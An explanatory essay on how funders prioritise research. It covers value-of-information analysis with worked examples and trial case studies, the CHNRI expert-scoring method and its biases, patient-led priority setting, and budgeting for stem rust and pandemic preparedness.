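Suppose a health service is considering a new treatment. Compared with current care, the treatment has a 0.6 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing 80, where the units might be years of healthy life. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, and keeping current care has a value of 0. Without further evidence, the service should therefore adopt the treatment, despite a 40% chance of being wrong. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) describes four measures of the value of further evidence.

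The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. If the service knew the truth, it would adopt the treatment only if it was good, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100, or 60. Deciding now has an expected value of 28, so the EVPI is 60 − 28, or 32. No study of the treatment can be worth more than this, so a funder can reject, without further analysis, any study that costs more.

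The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth about one parameter. Suppose a treatment gains 100 if it both works and is safe, and loses 80 otherwise. The probability that it works is 0.75, and the independent probability that it is safe is 0.8. Learning only whether it works would raise the expected value of the decision from 28 to 48, a gain of 20, while learning only whether it is safe would raise it to 44, a gain of 16. The funder should therefore consider studies of effectiveness first. The two gains add up to 36, more than the 32 gained from learning both facts, because either finding alone would prevent the loss from a treatment that is both ineffective and unsafe.

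Results from real trials are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular trial of a given size. Suppose a trial's result is correct 80% of the time, and the service adopts the treatment only if the result is positive.

| Treatment | Trial result | Probability | Decision | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Positive | 0.48 | Adopt | 48 |
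| Bad | Positive | 0.08 | Adopt | −6.4 |
| Good | Negative | 0.12 | Reject | 0 |
| Bad | Negative | 0.32 | Reject | 0 |

The decision is now worth 41.6, so the EVSI is 13.6. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI minus the cost of the trial. If the trial costs 5 in the same units, the ENBS is 8.6.

A trial that is right only 65% of the time would be worth nothing, because the treatment would still be the better choice after a negative result, so the service would adopt it anyway. Each percentage point of accuracy above 65% adds 0.92. The first dollars spent on a trial can therefore return nothing, and a funder may do better to pay for one adequate trial than for several small ones.

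*Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* (Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues, 2011) calculates a study's value to a whole population by multiplying the value per patient by the number of new patients each year. It then discounts each year's total and reduces it further to account for doctors who ignore the results and for the chance that newer evidence has made the results obsolete. The estimate depends heavily on which population is counted. British analyses typically count only the United Kingdom, which has less than 1% of the world's people, although doctors elsewhere can use the same results.

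### Was a head injury trial worth funding?

*Expected health benefits of additional evidence* (Claxton, Griffin and colleagues, 2013), written for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder, applied these ideas to past trials. One case was CRASH, a very large trial of corticosteroids for serious head injuries. Its investigators proposed it to Britain's Medical Research Council in 2000. Using only the evidence available at the time, the York economists asked whether the council had been right to fund it.

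Researchers had already run 19 smaller trials, whose pooled results on deaths slightly favored steroids but left a 26% chance that steroids increased deaths. To find out how much this uncertainty mattered, the economists drew many possible values for the true effect at random from the range the pooled results allowed. For each value, they calculated how many deaths a policy of giving steroids would cause, counting zero if steroids helped. The average was 40 deaths a year in Britain, which is the EVPI for a decision based on deaths alone.

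Adding disability to the analysis turned the evidence, on balance, against using steroids, because more of the patients who received them in the earlier trials had survived in a vegetative or severely disabled state. There was a 37% chance that this conclusion was wrong, and resolving the question was worth up to 1,067 years of full health annually.

Claxton and colleagues assumed the trial would report in 2004 and its results would stay useful until 2015. After discounting, the potential benefit was 8,946 years of full health, for a trial costing £2.2 million. The health service could have gained only 110 years by spending the same money on care, at about £20,000 for each year of full health. The 8,946 years are an upper limit, because the calculation assumes the trial would settle the question and doctors would follow the answer. The trial would still have been worthwhile if it had delivered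 a small fraction of them.

The trial may not have been the best one available. Claxton and colleagues note that nobody had done a similar analysis of the proposals the council rejected. A funder that approves every worthwhile trial as it arrives may run out of money before a better one comes along, so Claxton and colleagues suggest keeping a shortlist and periodically choosing the most valuable trials from it.

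CRASH enrolled 10,008 patients and found that steroids increased the risk of death or severe disability. Before the trial, doctors gave steroids to 64% of such patients in the United States and 12% in Britain. Practice changed dramatically afterwards. Claxton and colleagues reject counting the lives saved as proof that the council chose well. If no British doctor had been using steroids, the same result would have changed nothing in Britain, but the decision to run the trial could still have been right, because steroids might have turned out to help.

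### When doctors need persuading, not more evidence

The York study also covers streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Researchers tested it in a long series of trials from 1959 to 1988. The table shows how quickly the value of running another trial fell.

| Latest trial included | Chance that the drug reduces deaths | Most deaths that further evidence could avert each year in Britain |
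|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 69% | 6,264 |
| 1974 | 91% | 306 |
| 1979 | 98% | 27 |

Just before the 1979 trial reported, using streptokinase was already expected to avert 5,696 deaths a year. Getting doctors to act on the existing evidence was therefore worth far more than adding to it. Researchers nevertheless ran ten more trials by 1988. Some helped doctors choose between streptokinase and other treatments, but they also left many patients in control groups without a drug that was very likely to save lives. After 1979, the expected harm to patients in the next trial's control group was greater than the benefit its evidence could bring in a year.

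Claxton and colleagues use the term "value of implementation" for the gain from wider use of the best-supported treatment. They warn against running trials merely to persuade doctors, because publicity or financial incentives may persuade them more cheaply. But if doctors will change their practice only after a statistically significant result, a funder may have to pay for a larger trial than the decision requires. The economists calculated that CRASH was probably too large to be the most efficient way to settle the steroid question, but about the right size to convince doctors.

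### Minimal modeling

A full VOI analysis usually includes a computer model of how a disease progresses and how each treatment changes its course. Building one can take too long for a funder with many proposals to assess. Meltzer and colleagues use the term "minimal modeling" for methods that don't need a full model. These methods work best when an earlier trial has directly measured everything that matters to patients. An analyst can then resample that trial's patients many times and use the spread of results to estimate how much the trial's result might have varied by chance. If a treatment mainly affects quality of life, the analyst may need to add only a simple estimate of survival from standard life tables.

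This approach suits conditions whose outcomes appear quickly, such as sinusitis and advanced pancreatic cancer, the examples Meltzer and colleagues used. A treatment meant to prevent heart disease 20 years from now would need more modeling, because its main benefit would not appear during a short trial.

*A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return* (Tuffaha and Birch, 2022) used this approach to value an Australian trial called ARISE FLUIDS, mainly with information from its grant application. The trial was designed to test whether patients with septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection) do better with less intravenous fluid and earlier use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It would measure the number of days each patient spent alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days, so the valuation did not need a long-term model.

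Tuffaha and Birch assumed that the new approach would gain seven days per patient, with a 16% chance that it would bring no benefit. Adopting it without a trial would lose an average of 0.55 days per patient compared with knowing the truth. Avoiding this loss was worth A$66 million for 80,000 patients over ten years, at A$1,900 per hospital day. They added A$85 million for the benefit of persuading doctors to treat 10% of patients the new way. The total value was A$151 million, or about A$65 for each dollar of the trial's A$2.3 million budget.

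The two parts of this total rest on inconsistent assumptions. The first assumes that without the trial, all 80,000 patients would receive the new approach, while the second assumes that even a successful trial would extend it to only 10% of them. Applying the 10% to both parts reduces the total to about A$92 million, still 39 times the budget.

The assumed gain of seven days is more doubtful. The investigators considered an improvement of that size clinically important and designed the trial to detect it, but Claxton and colleagues stress that such a figure is not a forecast. If the expected gain had been zero, with the same uncertainty, the A$85 million would disappear, but the expected loss from choosing without a trial would rise from about 0.55 to 2.8 days per patient, because doctors would have no reason to prefer either approach. Optimism about a treatment can therefore make a trial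 look less necessary as well as more rewarding.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reported the trial's results in June. The median patient in each group spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. The margin of error was 2.7 days either way, which rules out a difference close to seven days. Fluid on the lungs affected 0.6% of patients treated with the new approach, compared with 5.0% of the other group. According to *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from MRINZ, a research institute that helped manage the trial, doctors can safely use either approach.

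This result does not by itself discredit the forecast, which included a 16% chance of no benefit. To test such forecasts, a funder would have to record them for many trials and check whether the actual gains matched the predicted gains on average.

Other shortcuts start from published cost-effectiveness studies. *Concomitant health benefits package design and research prioritisation* describes a tool that needs only the results of those studies' sensitivity analyses, which show how much a conclusion changes when the assumptions do. Applied to the services Malawi planned to fund, the tool identified three with especially uncertain evidence: male circumcision, treatment of acute malnutrition, and preventive tuberculosis treatment for people with HIV. Better evidence on these could avert up to about 122,000 DALYs.

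### Valuing proposals at a cancer trials network

The best evidence on how reviewers respond to such estimates comes from SWOG, a network that runs cancer trials with money from the US National Cancer Institute. Its executive committee decides which proposals to send to the institute for funding. Between February 2015 and December 2016, Carlson, Kim and colleagues gave the committee VOI estimates for nine proposals (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018).

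For each proposal, the researchers built a simple model with up to three states: alive before the trial's main endpoint (such as the cancer getting worse), alive after it, and dead. They simulated the results a trial of the planned size might produce, and compared the decisions doctors would make with and without those results. They checked their inputs with the trial's lead investigator and finished in time for the committee's normal review. Committee members scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate of the trial's value.

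| Cancer | Estimated value | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown original site | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | $0.73 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | −$0.03 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | −$0.07 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
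| Colorectal | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed, and so did the ranking, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score before the committee saw the estimate, and its score did not change. Scores worsened for all five proposals with negative estimated values, but also for two with positive values, and Carlson and colleagues found no significant relationship between the estimates and the changes. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some scores may have changed only because the committee reconsidered the proposals.

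The negative values arose because the estimates included the cost of treatment. A decision maker who can ignore information should never be worse off for having it, but a successful trial may lead doctors to adopt a drug that costs more than the value of its benefits, which the researchers set at $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Investigators complained that this penalized them for drug prices they didn't control. In response, the researchers added a version that counted only health benefits, in which every proposal had a positive value. Investigators studying rare cancers objected that population totals put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers also reported the value per patient.

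Both changes made the estimates more acceptable, but the second removes information a funder needs. If two trials cost the same and one would help ten times as many patients, the value per patient leaves out most of the reason to prefer the larger benefit.

At the end, five of the 12 committee members who answered a survey supported adding VOI to the review process, five were neutral and two were opposed.

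### What the analysis requires

Before the study begins, an analyst needs a prior, which gives a probability for each possible truth. SWOG's clinical experts found it hard to supply one. The researchers surveyed the whole disease committee, not only the people proposing the trial, and showed them how often past cancer trials had succeeded, to restrain their optimism. A small change in the prior can change the decision, as happens in the earlier example when only the probability that the treatment is good changes.

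| Probability that the treatment is good | Value of deciding now | EVPI | EVSI of the trial that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 22.4 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 32 | 13.6 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 16 | 0 |

If the trial costs 5, it is an excellent investment at a probability of 0.4 and a waste of money at 0.8. Analysts can disagree this much even when they start with the same data. Claxton and colleagues describe three trials of probiotics for severe pancreatitis, two small ones with encouraging results and a larger one that found more deaths. Under one standard method of pooling the trials, further research could avert at most three deaths a year in Britain. Another method, which gives the small trials more weight, makes a new trial look more valuable than CRASH.

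Defenders of VOI can reply that a funder who approves a trial without stating a prior still relies on one. Writing the prior down lets others challenge it and lets the funder see how much it would have to change to alter the decision. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't make the resulting number reliable.

Health economists also need a common measure of value to compare different outcomes. Resolving the uncertainty about three drugs for advanced ovarian cancer could have averted 227 deaths a year, compared with 40 from resolving the uncertainty about steroids after head injury. Claxton and colleagues caution that this does not make the cancer research a higher priority, because preventing a death from advanced ovarian cancer often extends life only briefly, while a head injury patient may live for decades.

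Basic research is harder to value because it doesn't inform a single decision. In the treatment example, the analyst could list two choices and say which result would favor each, but nobody can do this for a study of cell division that might contribute to unknown treatments 30 years later. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* (2020) therefore separates basic and preclinical science from research meant to inform near-term decisions about health care, and applies VOI only to the latter. The standard measures also leave out research into why patients respond differently to the same treatment, although Claxton and colleagues think economists could extend the methods to cover it.

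A funder can sometimes get around this by analyzing its own next decision instead of a doctor's. A pilot project may be worth paying for because its result will show whether to fund a larger program, and the same calculation could apply to a choice among alignment agendas. But the pilot's information is worth nothing if the funder wouldn't cancel the larger program after a failed pilot.

### How often funders have used it

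Few funders use VOI routinely. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* (2022) reviewed 78 studies of how organizations set research priorities. Only six used quantitative methods such as VOI, while 57 relied on surveys, workshops and similar ways of gathering opinions. Minelli and Baio, in *Value of Information* (2015), criticized such consensus methods because they tend to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* (2015) described VOI as gaining popularity among large British and American funders. But an editorial, *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization* (2020), found that funders still did not use quantitative methods routinely. Some fields also have few published VOI analyses. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* (2026) found only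 three.

There is even less evidence that VOI has changed what funders pay for. The York economists analyzed CRASH years after the council had funded it. At SWOG, the estimates did not reverse any decisions. Carlson and colleagues report a similar outcome from an earlier pilot in Britain's public program for evaluating health technologies. The program's committees found the results "interesting and potentially useful", but the results did not change their decisions.

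*Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation* suggests that technical complexity may explain the limited use of VOI in designing packages of health services. Carlson and colleagues think the barriers are mainly cultural. Their pilot supports this view, since they gave trained reviewers finished estimates on time and the decisions stayed the same. But the pilot covered only nine proposals at one network, SWOG, whose committee was choosing what to send to another funder, not dividing a fixed budget of its own. Reviewers who must drop one trial to pay for another might give the estimates more weight.

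Value of information (VOI) may be adopted more readily as a rule for when to stop testing. Trial Forge, an initiative to improve how researchers run trials, publishes guidance on whether a trial method, such as a way of recruiting patients, needs further testing. Its five original criteria would rarely have led anyone to stop, because there is so little evidence on most methods. In January 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* added a sixth criterion, based on VOI.

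## How do health agencies rank research ideas when there are few data?

Value of information (VOI) analysis needs a specific decision and a prior. An agency sorting through hundreds of early ideas for reducing newborn deaths has neither for most of them, so it may ask experts to score the ideas instead. A common method is CHNRI, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which developed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. Yoshida (2019), in *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities*, found that about a quarter of the health priority exercises published between 2000 and 2014 had used it. Rudan (2025), who led the method's development, counts more than 200 published CHNRI exercises in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*.

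### From a list of ideas to a ranking

A small management team first specifies the health problem, the people the research should help, how soon it should help them, and how much risk funders will accept. The team also chooses the criteria for ranking ideas, usually starting from a standard set of five. It then invites researchers and other experts to submit a few ideas each, and merges the duplicates.

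Next, each expert works alone to score every idea on every criterion. They answer yes (1 point), no (0) or unsure (0.5), or leave a blank if they know too little to judge. An idea's score on a criterion is the average of the answers, written as a percentage. If 80 experts answer, and 55 say yes, 13 are unsure and 12 say no, the score is (55 + 6.5)/80, or 77%.

The table shows the scores for one idea, a study of whether teaching health workers a simplified way to resuscitate newborns would reduce deaths.

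| Criterion | What the experts judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Could an ethical study answer the question? | 96 |
| Effectiveness | Would the research lead to something that works? | 91 |
| Deliverability | Could health services provide it, and would people accept it? | 94 |
| Burden reduction | Would it cut deaths and severe disability by at least 5% to 10%? | 77 |
| Equity | Would it help the most vulnerable people? | 92 |

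The five scores add up to 450, so the idea's overall score, their average, is 90. The team can also weight the criteria by asking a wider group, such as patients, health workers and members of the public, to rank them from 1 (most important) to 5. If all five mattered equally, each would have an average rank of 3, so a criterion's weight is 3 divided by its average rank. An average rank of 2.47 gives a weight of 1.21.

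Finally, the team publishes the ranking with a measure of the experts' agreement on each idea. This measure is the share of experts who gave the most common answer, averaged over the criteria.

### Ranking 205 ideas on newborn health

*Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* (Yoshida, Martines and colleagues, 2016) reports an exercise that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran with the charity Save the Children to set priorities for 2013 to 2025. The organizers invited 200 of the field's most productive researchers and 400 program experts, mainly managers of national health programs in poorer countries. Of these 600 people, 132 sent in 396 ideas, which the organizers reduced to 205. Each scorer had to make more than 1,000 judgments, and only 91 people completed the scoring.

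Overall scores ranged from 90 to 47. The resuscitation study came first, followed by ways to spread health workers' skills in managing babies who do not breathe at birth (88) and simple rules that community health workers could use to spot infections (86). Nine of the top ten ideas were about delivering existing treatments. The highest-ranked idea for discovering a new treatment, a more stable form of the substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open, did not make the top 50.

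The next table gives the median scores of the ten best ideas of each type. Development research improves existing treatments, for instance by making them cheaper.

| | Delivery | Development | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 92 | 84 | 76 |
| Effectiveness | 87 | 81 | 68 |
| Deliverability | 85 | 77 | 68 |
| Burden reduction | 68 | 56 | 46 |
| Equity | 84 | 74 | 54 |
| Overall score | 82 | 74 | 61 |
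| Agreement | 67 | 57 | 43 |

Experts disagreed most about discovery research. Across all 205 ideas, the share of experts who gave the most common answer ranged from 34% to 77%.

A study of whether nutritional supplements could prevent premature birth ranked 129th, although Yoshida and colleagues thought preventing premature birth might have the largest impact of all. They attribute the low rank to doubts that researchers could answer the question. Those doubts can be only part of the reason, because the experts gave discovery ideas their lowest scores on burden reduction, not on answerability.

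An earlier WHO exercise shows more clearly which kinds of ideas rank lowest. Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues (2011), in *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, had 45 experts score 158 research ideas. The top idea was to study what keeps families from seeking care for children with pneumonia. Of the 30 lowest-ranked ideas, 20 were for entirely new treatments or preventive measures, such as anti-inflammatory drugs. The experts saw almost no chance that these would reduce deaths by 2015, the deadline WHO had set.

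The management team's choice of deadline can therefore determine much of the ranking before anyone scores an idea. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the first 50 exercises and found that only three looked more than ten years ahead. They expect discovery research to score better when the deadline is 20 or 30 years away.

One remedy is to rank each type of research separately. *Newborn health research priorities beyond 2015* (2014), the *Lancet* version of the newborn results, lists a study of the causes of stillbirth as the fifth priority for discovery research, though the study ranked 116th overall. But the organizers then have to decide how much room to give discovery research, and they can't use the scores to do so.

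The method is more useful for comparing specific ideas within a field. In the pneumonia exercise, nine ideas were about oxygen treatment. A study of why health facilities lack oxygen ranked 11th, while a study of combining oxygen with drugs that widen the blood vessels in the lungs ranked 144th. A funder who scored "oxygen research" as a single program would have missed this difference.

### What "collective optimism" measures

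The method's developers describe its scores as "collective optimism," which Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues distinguish from "a real computation of likelihood or probability." A score of 77 for burden reduction reflects how many experts said yes. It does not mean that the research has a 77% chance of reducing the burden, or would reduce it by any particular amount.

Suppose every expert believes that idea A is certain to cut newborn deaths by 10%, and that idea B has a 30% chance of cutting them by 60% and otherwise does nothing. B is the better bet, because its expected reduction is 18%. But if the experts are asked whether each idea is likely to cut deaths by at least 10%, they will all say yes to A and no to B, so A will score 100 on burden reduction and B will score 0.

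Averaging the criteria causes another problem, which Alston and colleagues also found in agricultural scoring models. An idea with 100 on four criteria and 0 on answerability scores 80 overall. That would have tied for seventh place in the newborn exercise, even though no expert thought a study could answer the question. The original method lets stakeholders guard against this by setting a minimum score for each criterion. Few exercises have used these thresholds, and Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues report that stakeholders typically set them at 25% to 30%, so low that almost every idea passes.

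None of the five standard criteria covers the cost of the research, though deliverability can include whether people could afford the resulting treatment. Some teams add a cost criterion, and 11 of the first 50 exercises included "low cost." Without one, an idea that scores 90 and costs $20 million will rank above an idea that scores 80 and costs $1 million, although $20 million would pay for 20 projects like the second.

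The scores also don't measure marginal returns. Experts judge an idea as a whole, regardless of how much money it already has, so a well-funded line of work can rank first even if another dollar would add little to it. After the pneumonia exercise, WHO staff were pleased to find that the priorities agreed well with the research they already supported. They may have chosen well, but the agreement gave them no reason to think that those projects needed more money.

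WHO came closer to a budgeting exercise in 2009, when it showed funders the top ten research ideas for each of five causes of child death. Sixteen funding representatives divided an imaginary $100 among the ideas they thought most fundable. The average amount per idea ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. According to Rudan, the funders' preferences often differed from those of researchers and other stakeholders. The amounts showed what agencies were inclined to fund, but they weren't based on any estimate of what the money would achieve.

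### Whose values count?

Most exercises skip the stakeholders' weights. Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues report that over 75% of the first 50 left stakeholders out. The two reviews behind such figures give slightly different counts, with 38 exercises (76%) in Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues and 37 (74%) in the 2017 review. Organizers may have preferred no weights to weights from an unrepresentative group. Of the 12 exercises that Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues list as involving stakeholders, five reused weights from a single 2006 survey. The other seven consulted small groups, many of whose members were researchers or officials.

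Weights can change the order of ideas with similar scores. In the 2006 survey, members of an international network gave burden reduction a weight of 1.75 and the other criteria about 0.9 each. The newborn exercise used equal weights, which put wider use of an antiseptic on the umbilical cord ahead of better care during labor, by 79.6 to 79.2. With the survey's weights, better care during labor would lead by 78.1 to 75.2, because the experts expected it to prevent more deaths. Larger changes seem to be rare. Weighting left the same 20 ideas at the top in a South African exercise and the same 15 in an Indian one.

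Wazny and colleagues tried to get more representative weights by paying 1,051 people in 73 countries, most of them without a health background, to rate the importance of 15 criteria in an online survey. Average ratings for the five standard criteria ran from 4.32 to 4.42 out of 5. Weights proportional to those ratings would all be within about 1% of equal, so they would hardly affect any ranking. The 2006 survey produced much more uneven weights, at least partly because it made people rank the criteria, whereas people who can rate every criterion as important tend to do so. The weights therefore depend on how the organizers ask the question as well as on what the public values.

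### Would other experts produce the same ranking?

Rudan reports that rankings become stable once 45 to 55 knowledgeable experts have scored the ideas. The evidence comes from simulations in which Yoshida repeatedly drew random groups of experts from the full set of scorers in completed exercises and checked how closely each group's top 20 matched the original top 20. But the number of experts needed varied so much between exercises that Yoshida's thesis does not recommend a number. The first 50 exercises averaged 48 scorers, and the first, in South Africa, had six.

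Even with 91 scorers, the exact order of ideas in the newborn exercise means little, because the margins of error overlap, running from 71 to 82 for the tenth idea's score and from 65 to 78 for the fiftieth's. The difference between the top and the bottom of the list is much more reliable.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, because if most experts in a field share a mistaken belief, adding more of them will reproduce it. To test how well groups of experts judge, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues asked about 200 people factual questions with numerical answers. The group's average was close to the truth on questions from its own specialty, less accurate on general knowledge, and entirely inaccurate on another specialty. This is a good reason to leave the scoring to specialists, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict which research will succeed, because nobody can check those predictions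 yet.

Experts may also favor their own work. The same people propose the ideas and score them, and those with a stake in the result have the most reason to take part. Yoshida's thesis found that this self-selection bias could be substantial. In the newborn exercise, about one in six invited people completed the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the top ideas may reflect research already in progress. Researchers and program managers gave similar scores, which is mildly reassuring, but both groups might favor familiar approaches. The same bias could arise when AI safety researchers rate research in their own field.

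A larger sample of scorers would not remove the bias, but an organizer could measure it by asking scorers which ideas they work on and comparing their scores for those ideas with everyone else's. Some recent exercises have looked for clusters of experts who score alike, which can reveal a faction but not a belief that the whole field shares.

People close to the method have done most of this testing. Rudan co-supervised Yoshida's thesis and co-edits the journal that published the main reviews, and Yoshida coordinates such exercises at WHO. These ties make the problems they report more credible, but outsiders need to check the favorable findings.

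### Did research follow the rankings?

The original guidelines, *Setting priorities in global child health research investments* (2008), include a step for linking the scores to investment decisions. Yoshida found that the organizers of many priority-setting exercises stop once they have identified the priorities, without checking whether any money followed. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) reviewed 91 initiatives that used various methods and also found little evidence of follow-up.

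The newborn exercise is a rare exception. In *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022) searched for studies completed or begun between July 2014 and May 2022 on the exercise's 20 published priorities. They judged the uptake high for eight priorities and moderate for 11. Researchers had not adequately addressed the remaining one, whether training community health workers to treat serious infections in newborns at home is effective.

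These figures show that the experts chose questions researchers were willing to study, but not that the ranking caused the studies, because Gupta and colleagues did not examine the ideas that missed the list. Scientists who gave an idea a high score may have been planning to work on it anyway. A better test would compare ideas just above the cutoff with ideas just below it, since both groups would be about equally promising but only the first would have been publicized. Rudan agrees that the method's value still has to be tested against what would have happened without it.

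### Letting patients choose the questions

The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2004, gives patients a much larger role. For each condition, it brings together patients, their carers and clinicians. They collect questions through a survey, remove those that research has already answered, and shorten the list. At a final workshop, they discuss the remaining questions and agree on a top ten.

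Patients can judge which symptoms and side effects matter most to them, which researchers may overlook. Wazny and colleagues describe a comparison of the Alliance's priorities with ongoing research, in which research chosen without patients' help was much more likely to focus on drugs. The Alliance's approach therefore suits a funder choosing questions for clinical trials or deciding which outcomes to measure. It suits laboratory research less well, because patients have little basis for judging an idea's prospects there. Discussion also gives persuasive participants more influence than they would have in a CHNRI exercise, where everyone scores alone.

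The CHNRI method is better suited to reducing hundreds of technical ideas to a shortlist at low cost. Its separate scores let a funder see whether an idea ranked low because experts thought it unanswerable, ineffective or unfair. The funder can also use low agreement among the experts to find ideas that need a closer look before rejection. With a shortlist, the funder can then afford to estimate what each remaining project would cost and how much it might achieve.

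## How are research budgets set for harms that have not happened yet?

Agricultural and health funders usually start from a measured quantity, such as a crop's yearly value or a disease's burden in DALYs. They have less data when the research aims to prevent a future disaster. Economists have tried to estimate the average yearly loss from rare crop disease epidemics and human pandemics, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has asked experts to rank the threats.

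### Maintenance research

Research on stem rust, a fungus that can kill wheat, is a long-running example of maintenance research, which protects existing yields. CIMMYT, the CGIAR center for maize and wheat, quotes the economist Philip Pardey as saying that any solution to stem rust "sows the seeds of its own destruction." Breeders add resistance genes to wheat, the fungus evolves until it can infect the new varieties, and breeders have to find other genes.

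When maintenance research succeeds, harvests stay the same, so a funder can easily mistake it for research that achieved nothing. Cutting it also does little visible harm at first, because farmers go on growing resistant varieties until a new form of the stem rust fungus appears. Breeders then need years to find new resistance genes and breed them into varieties that suit each region. Funders cut spending on stem rust resistance during the decades when the disease was under control. In 1999, scientists in Uganda detected Ug99, a form of the fungus that most of the popular wheat varieties could not resist, and by 2013 it had reached Iran.

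### A budget for stem rust

In *Right-Sizing Stem-Rust Research* (2013), Pardey and colleagues asked whether spending on stem rust research should rise again. They had to compare actual harvests with what harvests would have been without the research. Since nobody can observe the latter, they estimated the losses without research from long-run records, which in the United States cover more than a century, and from climate models of where the fungus could thrive.

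*A probabilistic bio-economic assessment* describes this kind of calculation for leaf rust, a related disease. The researchers estimated a probability distribution of yearly losses from the records of American states, applied versions of it to wheat areas in 15 zones around the world, and projected average losses for 2000 to 2050.

Economists need the whole distribution of annual losses because rust does almost no damage in many years. Suppose a region lost nothing in 80 of the past 100 years, 2% of its wheat in 15 years and 10% in the other five. Its average annual loss is 0.8%. An analyst who treated an epidemic year as typical would overstate the loss by a factor of 12.5.

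Pardey and colleagues estimated that without research, stem rust would have destroyed 6.2 million tonnes of wheat a year between 1961 and 2009. That is 1.3% of the harvest, worth $1.12 billion a year. According to CIMMYT's summary of the study, *Science magazine* (2013), this was much lower than previous estimates. The economists concluded that the world could justify spending $51 million a year on stem rust research, about double what it had spent in recent decades.

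The averted loss is 22 times the proposed budget. Ignoring discounting, the whole budget would pay for itself if it prevented 5% of the loss, and the extra $25 million or so would if it prevented a further 2%. Both thresholds are low, so $51 million looks safe to spend. It may not be the best amount, because the comparison doesn't show how fast the marginal return falls as the budget grows.

The estimate assumes that future epidemics will resemble past ones. For leaf rust, replacing the cautious loss distribution with a more severe one raises the projected loss from $1.5 billion to $3.3 billion a year. Even the lower figure supports a budget of $50.5 million. A form of rust much worse than any on record would make both figures too low, but breeders would still know what to work on because they have bred resistance to rust many times before.

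### How likely is a severe pandemic?

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) had to estimate how often severe pandemics occur. Such pandemics are so rare that economists need centuries of data to do this, but medicine and living conditions have changed greatly over that time.

Glennerster and colleagues adopted a method from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), which compiled a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. The number of epidemics per year varied widely over that time, but the ratio of small to large ones stayed about the same. They therefore used the long record, mainly the 271 epidemics with known deaths and durations, to estimate how severe an epidemic is likely to be, and only the most recent 20 years to estimate how often epidemics occur.

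Let i be an epidemic's severity, in deaths per 1,000 people worldwide per year. With the study's numbers filled in, the chance that an epidemic at least this severe arrives in a given year is:

P(i) = 0.133 × (1 + 125 × (i − 0.001))^(−0.71)

This is a generalized Pareto distribution, which is often used to model rare, extreme events. The exponent, −0.71, determines how quickly probability falls as severity rises. Among severe pandemics, those ten times as deadly are about a fifth as likely, so they add about twice as many expected deaths. If severity had no upper limit, the expected number of deaths would be infinite.

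The economists therefore had to cap severity, so they treated every pandemic that would exceed 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year as if it caused exactly 17.8. This is the severity of the 1918 flu if it killed 100 million people over three years, the highest estimate they considered credible. The last two columns of the table follow from their formula and this cap.

| Pandemic | Severity | Yearly chance of one at least this severe | Share of all expected deaths |
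|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, as the study measures it | 0.32 | 1 in 105 | 86% |
| 1918 flu, if it killed 32 million | 5.7 | 1 in 790 | 55% |
| 1918 flu, if it killed 100 million | 17.8 | 1 in 1,800 | 32% |

Almost a third of the expected deaths come from pandemics that should occur about once in 1,800 years, but the historical record covers only about 400 years. The estimate for these pandemics therefore depends more on the shape of the fitted curve and the choice of cap than on historical data.

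The less extreme figures are also uncertain. A severity of 0.32 for Covid-19 corresponds to about 7.5 million deaths over three years, but the study also gives the toll as 21.3 million. With the higher toll, the same formula implies that a pandemic like Covid-19 happens once every 220 years on average. Estimates of the chance of another 1918 flu have also changed. Before correcting their analysis in 2023, Marani and colleagues estimated it at 0.27% to 1.75% a year, depending on the period. The formula above, which uses the corrected analysis and the low recent rate of epidemics, gives about 0.13% a year.

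### From deaths to dollars

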